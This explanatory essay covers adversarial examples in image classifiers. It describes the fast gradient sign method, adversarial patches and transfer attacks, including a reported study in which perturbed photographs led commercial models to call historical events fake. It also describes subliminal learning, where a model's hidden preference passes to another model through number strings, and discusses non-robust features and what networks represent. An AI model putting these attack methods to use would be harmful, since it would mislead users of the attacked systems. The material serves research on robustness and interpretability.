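# Adversarial Examples: Signals Humans Cannot Perceive and Concepts Humans Do Not Have

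## What adversarial examples are and what it means to attribute a concept to a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model classifies it differently but people would not. Most of the well-known cases are photographs. For example, a person still sees a panda in the altered picture, but the model now labels it as another animal. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term, and thousands of papers have since been published on making such inputs and defending against them. Engineers treat the subject mainly as a security problem. People also use adversarial examples as evidence about what goes on inside a neural network, and some have drawn rather large conclusions from them, such as that networks have no real concepts or that they have concepts no human shares.

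### From pixels to labels

An image classifier receives a photograph as a long list of numbers. Each pixel of a color picture has three, for the intensity of red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. The numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each possible label, such as "panda" or "gibbon". A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which researchers interpret as probabilities.

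The weights come from training. An algorithm runs labeled pictures through the network, measures the error with a cost function and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the cost. ImageNet, the standard collection for this work, has 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. The procedure doesn't prescribe which properties of a picture the network must use. A feature, in the broad sense used here, is any function of the input that a model can use in its prediction, whether or not a person could name it. It could be the shape of an ear or something incidental in the background. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) cites a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow behind them.

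### The panda and the gibbon

Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples by searching for the smallest change to a picture's pixels (the perturbation) that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. They found an adversarial example for every network and every picture they tried. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen pictures until the network labeled each one an ostrich.

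Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits, so strong that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly sixteen times weaker reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size.

The panda came a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, correctly labeled a panda. They added a faint pattern, and the label became "gibbon". Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one step. For each number in the picture, calculus tells whether raising it or lowering it would increase the network's error. The method then moves every number by the same small amount, ε, in the harmful direction:

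x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, x̃ the adversarial one, y the correct label, θ the network's weights and J the cost.

ε limits how much any single pixel value can change but not how many can change, and this method changes nearly all of them. For the panda, ε was .007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it makes little sense for a classifier to respond to differences finer than the precision of its input.

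Such small steps can matter because their effects add up. Consider one unit that sums n weighted inputs, where the weights have average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. For a fixed limit per pixel, the effect on the total therefore grows with the number of pixels, and a photograph has a great many.

A change with a small ε can still be visible. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a standard software package for these attacks, notes that a larger ε fools a model more often and makes the change easier for a person to detect. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of .25, a quarter of the range from blank paper to full ink. At that setting, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the digits wrong. People can easily see the change in those images,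 but they still read the digits correctly.

The same paper made adversarial training a practical remedy. This method trains a model on perturbed inputs along with ordinary ones, so that its classifications resist perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original picture and the loss on its perturbed version, and they computed fresh perturbations as the network changed. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they tried training with random noise of the same maximum size, which left the error rate at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another. When the adversarially trained network still made errors, its average confidence in them was 81.4%.

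### Patches, nonsense images and transfer

An attacker does not have to hide the change to an image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a small, garish sticker and placed it on a table beside a banana. A classifier had labeled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence, but with the sticker there it chose "toaster" with 99% confidence. They optimized the sticker's pattern over many photographs, with random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work in scenes they had never photographed. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, was much less effective. Patterned spectacle frames can also fool face recognition. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), reproduces a case in which a pair of them led a network to identify a female researcher as a male colleague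 88% of the time.

Some adversarial examples are made without starting from a photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by randomly mutating a population of pictures and keeping the ones a classifier scored highest. For handwritten digits, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce meaningless images that the network labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. When the algorithm mutated pixels individually, the median confidence after 20,000 generations was about 22%, though for 45 of the 1,000 classes it produced images resembling television static that scored 99% or more. A second method, which favored regular patterns, reached a median of 88% in a quarter as many generations.

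These nonsense images are not strictly adversarial examples, since nobody altered a recognizable picture to make them, but the literature usually discusses them together. Not all of them are pure nonsense. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and that the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Once told the label, a person can often find the features that led to it. People can't see the pattern in a faint perturbation, but they can see the one in a sticker or an evolved image and are surprised only by the label.

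An adversarial example made for one model often fools others, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues reported it in the first paper on adversarial examples. They made adversarial digits for one small network and fed them to another with layers of a different size, which misread 20.3% of them. Stronger random noise caused the second network no errors. The first network misread only 6.6% of the adversarial digits made for the second. Transfer also occurred between networks trained on entirely separate sets of digits.

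The transfer of adversarial examples between networks has remained common but uneven. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared over a hundred methods under uniform conditions, with ε at 16/255. With a standard method, examples made on one convolutional network (a type whose units each process a small patch of the image) caused an error rate of 57.9% in a second convolutional network and 14.5% in a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. One of the stronger methods raised these rates to 84.6% and 46.3%.

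Adversarial examples also fool commercial systems that answer questions about pictures. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used public models and a decade-old technique to perturb eight photographs of famous historical events. Grok 4.2 then labelled the events fake in 97.5% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 37.5%. Later that year, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, reached success rates of up to 93% against commercial models without querying them while preparing the attack. Researchers disagree about why attacks transfer between models. Some hold that the patterns are non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary pictures but can be reversed by a small perturbation.

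### What it takes to represent fur

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers of this kind "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts with nothing behind them. This is a claim about the inside of the network, but they based it on the network's outputs. To judge whether the outputs can support that claim, we need to know what it would mean for a network to have a concept.

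Researchers do sometimes credit a network with something like concepts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the connections between units in InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet, the design in the panda case). They describe a unit that detects dog heads and draws on earlier units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Someone who explains the label "dog" by saying that the network represents fur is picking out a part of the network, either a single unit or a combination of several, and making two claims about it. The first is that activity in this part raises the score for "dog". The second is that the part is about fur, and that this is why its activity makes sense as a step toward the label.

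*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, which is the part inside the network, from its content, which is what the vehicle is about. In the technical literature, "feature" can mean either one, which causes a good deal of confusion. One can know everything about a vehicle's causes and effects inside the network and still be unsure of its content. For example, a unit that responds to every dog in a collection of photographs might be tracking fur, the color brown, or a fine-grained texture that carpets also have.

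Attributing a concept to a unit therefore requires tests. Olah and colleagues offer seven for a family of units that they think detect curves. They generated images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, and curves appeared. They collected the photographs that activate it most, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated pictures until one unit stopped responding and its neighbor started. They worked out from the incoming weights how the units detect curves, checked that later units use the result to detect circles and spirals, and set the weights by hand, which produced much the same behavior. Together, these tests make a strong case that the units detect curves. However, they also report a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and no single word covers all three.

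Freiesleben reduces the matter to two requirements. A part of a model represents a concept if

- the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept (he calls this coactivation), and
- removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's prediction.

He uses "represents" the way a scientist does when saying that the variable m represents mass in Newton's law of gravitation. He does not suggest that networks have minds.

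The second requirement can fail even when the first appears to hold. Freiesleben discusses a well-known attempt to match units in image classifiers with things that people had outlined in photographs. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". Yet when the researchers removed units that matched a class, performance on that class fell by only about 8% on average, although in one extreme case it fell by half. Freiesleben concludes that such units probably do not represent the concept, even if they activate reliably in response to it. His argument counts against locating the concept in any single unit, but the concept might still be spread over many units.

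He deliberately offers no full definition of a concept and relies on two roles that most philosophers accept. A concept sorts things into those it applies to and those it does not, and it enables whoever has it to do something. For example, a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. He defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. Which concepts are human therefore changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had concepts for hunting that are now lost. A non-human concept is one that no person currently uses or can communicate about, and a concept that is non-human today could be ordinary in twenty years.

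By these requirements, the panda experiment is weak evidence of any particular concept. It does not identify a part of GoogLeNet, or show what else such a part responds to or what happens without it. Freiesleben thinks adversarial examples, together with later experiments, suggest that networks learn some human and some non-human concepts. But of the panda he writes only that the model relies on "features" that humans do not. This is a much weaker claim than attributing a concept to the model, because any useful function of the pixels counts as a feature.

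### Content and error

Calling GoogLeNet's answer about the panda a mistake raises a further difficulty. A state can be wrong only if it has content, meaning that it is about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that whether a belief is true depends on how the world is and also on which belief it is.

A household thermometer hung on a wall in full sun may read 35 degrees when the air is at 25. The reading is wrong about the air, although it correctly gives the temperature of the liquid in the tube. We call it an error only because the thermometer is there to show the temperature of the air, a purpose it had before the sun reached the wall. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws the same distinction between information, which is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history and is always true, and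 a representation, which is meant to represent something and so can be false. Tree rings, an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), carry information about a tree's age without representing it, so they cannot misrepresent it.

A state misrepresents when it is wrong about its object, so something must determine the state's content independently of the error. Suppose a part of the network that is normally active for gibbons becomes active for the altered panda. The part misrepresents the panda if its content is "gibbon", but it is correct if its content is a fine pattern that is common in photographs of gibbons and present in the altered image. Freiesleben's two requirements do not decide between these descriptions, because under either one the part may be active in the same cases and contribute to the prediction in the same way. Theories of content disagree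 about what does decide between them.

The philosopher Harding includes misrepresentation among her criteria for representation in networks. On her view, representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects that criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. That may be right as a rule for finding representations, but it is harder to discuss adversarial examples without the notion of misrepresentation, because the usual description of the panda case, that the network took a panda for a gibbon, already implies it.

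GoogLeNet responded to a pattern that no person looking at the photograph could see. The change of label does not show whether the network applied a concept humans do not have, misapplied one of ours, or did neither.

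## An unseen signal and an unfamiliar concept are different things

Freiesleben argues that adversarial attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all and only human concepts. His example of what a network might use instead is the texture typical of sweaters. It predicts the label "sweater" very well, but people don't rely on it, probably because other features are easier to recognize from a distance. Yet people can see this texture and have words for it, such as "ribbed" and "cable-knit". They just don't need it to tell a sweater from a shoe. A feature that people ignore in some task may therefore be both visible and familiar.

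Whether people can detect the signal a system responds to is a separate question from whether anybody has the concept the system uses to sort its inputs. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Human concept | Non-human concept |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptible signal | A ball that a network labels "baseball" because of its red stitching | A pattern in a chess position that a program uses and no player has identified |
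| Imperceptible signal | A patient's sex, which a network predicts from a photograph of the retina | "Interaction fingerprints" in proteins, if Buckner's conjecture about them is right |

In the chess example, people can see every piece but lack the concept that makes sense of the arrangement. An odd concept can still be human. Philosophers invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain time or blue after it, and the concept counts as human by Freiesleben's definition because philosophers use it and communicate about it.

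The example in the last cell is speculative. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes proteins fold into, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Buckner cites later work suggesting that networks may predict these shapes by using interaction fingerprints, which are patterns spread along the whole chain of amino acids. He speculates that these fingerprints, like the patterns behind adversarial examples, are complex, widely distributed, useful for prediction and beyond human understanding. A confirmed example would be hard to produce, because a researcher who described a fingerprint well enough to prove the case would come close to giving humans the concept, and the example would then no longer belong in the cell.

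The altered panda belongs in the bottom row, but the experiment does not tell us in which column.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists have examined retinas since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network on nearly 1.8 million retinal photographs, and it could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for "male" than it gives a randomly chosen woman. Guessing yields 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.

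Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close to this figure in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, with about a tenth as many photographs. They wrote no code; an automated Google platform designed and trained the network. On later photographs of people outside the training set, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and identified sex correctly 86.5% of the time.

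The signal seems to depend partly on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, the network's accuracy was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% for eyes with disease there. Korot and colleagues also tested it on 714 photographs that the graders had rejected as too poor to assess, and it still got 77.0% of them right. They infer that the network responds to subtle variations in brightness that people probably cannot distinguish.

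This case may be too easy, because the researchers supplied the familiar categories "male" and "female" as labels. The network might still reach those labels through concepts that nobody has. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked for the features that a network uses to get from photograph to label. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs, leaving out diseased eyes so that it could not rely on illnesses more common in one sex. Its AUC was 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital, while a network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

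Delavari and colleagues then marked the areas of photographs that most influenced the network's answer, and altered photographs until the network scored them as more male or more female. From these pictures they drew 14 hypotheses, such as that men's blood vessels cover more of the retina. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. In male eyes, the vessel network is longer, has more nodes and more branches, and covers more of the upper outer retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, is also darker.

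Anyone can understand these features, but they differ only slightly between men and women. Men had an average of 349 nodes and women 333, with a standard deviation of more than 50 in each group. Delavari and colleagues taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and tested them before and after on picking the male eye from a pair. Their accuracy rose from 51.6%, no better than chance, to 65.9% after about 15 minutes of instruction and practice. Thirty-one people with no experience of such photographs improved from 52.0% to 66.2%.

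So people could see and describe part of the difference between the sexes once someone told them where to look. The experiment doesn't establish that the network used the same five features. Testing that would require removing them from the photographs and checking whether the network's accuracy fell. The features also leave much unexplained. Since the test used pairs, 65.9% correct corresponds roughly to an AUC of 0.66, well below the 0.97 of Poplin and colleagues. Measurements clinicians already knew, such as vessel angles and optic disc shape, do somewhat better. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a combination of them gave an AUC of 0.78 in young adults.

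More recent work has not identified the features that networks use to predict sex from retinal photographs. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, assembled 2,967 photographs of eyes with diabetic disease, matching the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity and blood sugar. They trained networks on 2,071 of these photographs, and the better network had an AUC of 0.75 on 448 others kept back for testing. Its predictions depended mainly on the central retina in women and on the optic disc and outlying vessels in men. As they point out, maps that show which regions affect a network's predictions do not identify the feature it uses there. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) describes the specific features as still elusive.

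### Race in X-rays

Radiologists widely assume that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). They define race as a social, political and legal construct, which makes it a human concept. They used three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 200,000 images, and tested every network on the two collections it was not trained on. The AUC in these tests ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

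They then tested possible explanations, mostly one at a time. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the image, to suppress information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. Training on a set with an equal distribution of disease lowered the AUC more, to 0.75. Balancing a collection this way usually means discarding images, so the smaller training set may account for some of that drop.

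The signal had no clear location either. In most cases, a network given only one ninth of the image did almost as well as one given all of it. Gichoya and colleagues also separated the coarse variations in brightness, which carry the large shapes, from the fine ones, which carry texture and edges. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the study, describes filtering an image's frequencies, turning the result back into an image and training a network on it. Networks trained only on the fine variations still performed well when the images had no recognizable structure left. The radiologists on the team could not tell that these images were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible for the predictions.

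Some later studies suggest that the explanation lies in how the images were made. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that technical settings, such as the view from which the X-ray was taken, contribute heavily to race detection. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of radiology images differ. The paper applies the system to X-rays that a classifier had confidently sorted as White or Asian, and attributes the classifier's success largely to non-biological confounders. Neither result settles the matter, because Gichoya and colleagues found that performance held up in networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital. Also, a system that works in words can find only differences that have names, and the classifier may not have used the differences that the system found.

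Magnetic resonance images of the heart provide clearer evidence. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that networks could still predict race accurately from images with the heart removed, but were less accurate on images cropped tightly around the heart. The networks responded most strongly to fat under the skin and to flaws in the image. Radiologists are familiar with both but had no reason to connect them with race.

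A network can also carry information about race without using it. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) examined three networks that convert chest X-rays into general-purpose summaries. A simple linear model could recover race from these summaries with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.78, depending on the network. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reviews earlier findings that networks trained for diagnosis encode race about as strongly as a network trained on the everyday photographs of ImageNet, so diagnostic training apparently added little racial information. Such a network may meet Freiesleben's first requirement for representing a concept, which is activity in the presence of its instances, but this does not show that the activity plays any part in the diagnosis.

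### A fondness for owls in strings of numbers

The input can also be something other than a picture. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Anyone can read a pulse or blood pressure off a chart, but few people would expect it to indicate the patient's race.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed one language model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a second model, the student, on the resulting numbers, which contained no mention of owls. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterward. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) adds that the acquired trait can also show in the student's style. For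 example, a student whose teacher was obsessed with cats might begin an answer with "Purrfect!"

Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and the student started from different base models. This makes it unlikely that the strings contain a general code for "owl" that any sufficiently capable reader could learn. It seems more likely that they push the student's weights toward the teacher's, and that this works only if the two models were similar to begin with. The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

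A preference for owls is a familiar concept, so subliminal learning belongs in the same cell as the retinal photographs. Here, though, a person can see every digit clearly and still has no way to tell an owl-loving model's numbers from another model's.

### Feathers that look plain to people

Buckner gives another example of a pattern that people cannot see. Most people have three types of color-detecting cell in the retina, but many animals and a few people, called tetrachromats, have four. Plumage that looks bland to a person may be highly conspicuous to a bird choosing a mate. Buckner considers the extra colors real patterns in the plumage, even if people with three types of cell cannot grasp them.

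"Grasp" could mean perceiving a signal or having a concept of it. In many birds the fourth type of cell responds to ultraviolet light, which people normally cannot see. People still have the concept of ultraviolet and can use it and communicate about it. Physicists define ultraviolet by its wavelength, and ornithologists can photograph it, sort feathers by how much of it they reflect, and test whether females prefer males that reflect more.

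The bird's own category may be a color rather than "ultraviolet", and perhaps nobody can fully understand a color without having seen it. Freiesleben accepts that animals have some concepts of their own, and a bird might well sort its potential mates in a way that no ornithologist has worked out. But its fourth type of color cell shows only that it receives a signal that people miss. To show that it also has a concept people lack, researchers would have to study how it chooses mates and what else it does with the category.

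### What "imperceptible" depends on

A few people are tetrachromats, so even a color that most people cannot see may be visible to someone. Training can also change what people can discern. *Evolution of Oculomics* (2026), a review of what doctors can learn about general health from the eye, states that even human experts cannot discern sex in retinal scans. The 26 ophthalmologists could not do it before their lesson, but afterward they could, though not very well.

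Their years of practice gave them no advantage over the novices, either before or after the lesson. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sexing day-old chicks, a skill that people thought took long experience. Once researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices quickly matched the professionals. In both cases the hard part was finding out what to look for.

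What a person can detect also depends on the instrument and the time available. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from retinal photographs and 0.90 from optical coherence tomography, which scans the retina in depth. Some of the difference between the sexes may lie below the surface, where neither people nor networks can detect it from an ordinary photograph. Some perturbations fool people who see a picture only briefly, but the ophthalmologists could look at each pair for as long as they liked, so lack of time does not explain their initial failure.

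A claim that a change is imperceptible is incomplete unless it specifies who looked, for how long, with what equipment and after what training. The size limit ε does not provide this information because it describes only the image.

### Making the signal visible

If a signal is puzzling only because people can't see it, making it visible should remove the puzzle. This works for the feathers, where a camera that displays ultraviolet as a visible color gives an ornithologist everything she needs to sort the birds. With the retina, pointing out the vessels and the dark area around the optic disc explained part of the network's advantage, but the rest remains unexplained.

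Amplification seems to help very little with the X-rays. Filtering out the coarse variations leaves only fine detail, and radiologists who looked at such images saw less than before, probably because the evidence consists of many slight differences all over the picture. A network can add these up, much as the tiny changes to the panda's pixels add up, but a person cannot. In the number strings, there is nothing to amplify because every digit is already legible.

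Amplification can at best move a case from the bottom row of the table to the top, not from the right-hand column to the left. If Buckner is right about protein fingerprints, biologists looking at a colored display of them would be like the chess player who sees every piece but misses the idea. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the panda's perturbation at full strength next to the photograph. It is visible as colored static, but nobody can tell by looking what in it shifts the classifier toward "gibbon".

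## Retraining experiments: do the invisible patterns carry information?

The static that turned the panda into a gibbon means nothing to a person, but it might still contain information about gibbons. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by training new networks on adversarial examples with seemingly wrong labels, then checking how well the networks classified ordinary photographs. The networks did far better than chance. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a perturbation often works by altering patterns that do predict the label. This paper made the notion of a non-robust feature influential, and most later arguments about what adversarial examples reveal start from it.

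### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that takes a picture x and returns a number. They rescale each feature so that its average over all pictures is zero and its variance is one. With two classes, the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over the distribution the pictures come from. The product is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so the condition means that the feature tends to agree with the label.

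A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes, and "inf" means the lowest value they can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when γ is zero.

Ordinary training takes no account of the second condition, so it exploits robust and non-robust features alike.

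### A toy case with 3,072 numbers

CIFAR-10, the collection that Ilyas and colleagues used most, consists of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that every number is 0.01 above some background value in pictures labeled "cat" and 0.01 below it in pictures labeled "dog". Suppose also that each number has independent random noise added to it, with a standard deviation of 0.3, thirty times the size of the shift.

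Someone who guessed "cat" whenever a single number exceeded the background would be right only 51.3% of the time. Averaging all 3,072 numbers leaves the shift at 0.01 but divides the noise by the square root of 3,072, about 55, reducing it to 0.0054. The shift is then 1.85 times the noise, so the same rule applied to the average is right about 97% of the time.

An attacker who lowers every number in a cat picture by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, moves the average to where it would be for a dog. If the attacker also raises every number in the dog pictures by 0.02, accuracy falls to about 3%. Random changes of the same size make almost no difference because they nearly cancel out. By the definitions, the rescaled average has a usefulness of 0.88, which drops to −0.88 under the worst change of 0.02 per number. If the attacker could change each number by only 0.005,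 usefulness would still be 0.44 and the feature would count as robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on ε as well as on the data.

A person who looked at one of these pictures would see noise. (The shift could also go up in some places and down in others, following a fixed pattern. The arithmetic would be the same, and the overall brightness would give no clue.) As with the retinal photographs, the imperceptible signal indicates an ordinary concept, in this case cat or dog.

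Ilyas and colleagues analyze a more general case of this kind, in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. They prove that vulnerability arises when the directions that help tell the clouds apart don't match the attacker's measure of distance. Such cases show what is possible, but the results may not hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that on clouds like these a classifier can reach perfect accuracy even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, and notes that this does not carry over to CIFAR-10.

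### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

For the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then gave every training picture a new label, chosen at random in one version and shifted to the next class on the list in another, so that every bird became a "cat" and every deer a "dog". They perturbed each picture until the network classified it as its new label. The square root of the summed squares of the changes was at most 0.5, which allows a change of about 0.009 in each pixel value if spread evenly. To a person, the new dataset looks like the old one with the labels mixed up.

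They trained a second network from scratch on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly when trained on the random labels and 43.7% when trained on the shifted ones, compared with 95.3% for training on the original collection and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

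The toy case shows how this could happen. Raising every number in a dog picture by 0.02 gives it exactly the average a cat picture would have. If the altered picture is labeled "cat", a new classifier can learn from it that a high average means "cat", which is also true of unaltered pictures. If the picture also shows a recognizable dog, the classifier could instead learn that dog shapes mean "cat", a rule that fits all the altered training pictures but fails completely on the test.

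Because the training labels were shifted, the two rules give different answers on test pictures. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the second network on test pictures with labels shifted in the same way, which are the answers the visible-shape rule gives. It got only 16.2% right, so it relied more on the faint patterns than on the shapes. As a control, they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which makes little use of non-robust features. A network trained on those pictures did learn the visible-shape rule, scoring 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the true ones.

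### Removing the non-robust features

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a collection of pictures with only robust features. They adversarially trained a network and took the activity of its last layer before the output as a list of the features it used. For each training picture, they started from a different, randomly chosen picture and changed its pixels step by step until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer as the training picture. They gave the result the training picture's label. Features the network did not use should then keep their values from the random starting picture and have no connection with the label.

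They trained a new network on this collection in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, and then attacked it. For comparison, they built a second collection by the same method from an ordinary network. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Training | Untouched pictures | Attacked, ε = 0.25 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
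| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Collection built from the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Collection built from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

With only the pictures changed, ordinary training produced a much less vulnerable network, although it gave only part of the benefit of adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues infer that the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data.

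Later work has weakened this second result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the collection and found that accuracy fell to about 12% under a stronger set of attacks that could change each number by up to 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 2.0% at a limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network they had used to build the collection. Their explanation is that a collection of pictures does not determine which features a network will extract from it. When they repeated the procedure on the new network, the resulting pictures looked much like those from an ordinary network, so non-robust features had apparently returned.

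The effect of adversarial training is easier to check in small artificial networks, where the researcher decides in advance which features are weak. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found that adversarial training made such a network discard exactly the 70 weak features out of 100. This also reduced superposition, the storing of more features than a network has dimensions.

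### Does the first network leak into the second?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. Several comments concern the origin of the mislabeled pictures. In the version with shifted labels, the second network was trained only on mislabeled pictures, but the first network, which determined every perturbation, was trained on 50,000 correctly labeled ones.

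*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether visible features might have slipped in with the perturbations. A small perturbation can make a bird very slightly more catlike, in ways a person might recognize if the effect were stronger. When the labels are random, the picture's original features don't count against this faint resemblance, so a network could learn from it. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten features known to be robust. It reached 23.5% on the untouched test pictures after training on the randomly labeled collection, and 6.8%, less than chance, after training on the shifted labels. Part of the 63.3% accuracy from random labels may therefore come from robust features, which makes the 43.7% from shifted labels better evidence that the invisible patterns carry information.

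In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the perturbations were not needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for just two passes through the data, had it label all 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered pictures, with the first network's false labels, got 49.7% of the test pictures right.

Wallace also took a network trained on handwritten digits and had it label photographs of clothing, so that a dress might become an "8". A new network trained only on these photographs and labels classified real digits with 91% accuracy. In a third demonstration, Wallace assigned random labels to 32 random points in a square and trained a small network to reproduce them. A second network, trained on adversarial examples for the first, recovered 23 of the 32 labels. Since the labels were random, the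 second network had no general pattern to find, and its success must have come from the first network's particular way of dividing the square.

Wallace calls this model distillation. The first network's answers, including its errors, carry information about how it computes them, and a second network trained on them partly reconstructs that computation. In a broadly similar way, Cloud and colleagues' language model passed on a preference for owls through strings of numbers, but this effect depended on both models having the same starting point.

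In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accept much of this description but deny that it conflicts with their thesis. Their results held when the two networks had different designs, so the second network could not have just copied the first one's weights. It must have learned features, and those features worked on new photographs. They suggest that Wallace's half-trained network associated green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labeled a horse in a green field "frog". A network that learns from this error to connect green with frogs will label some real frogs correctly.

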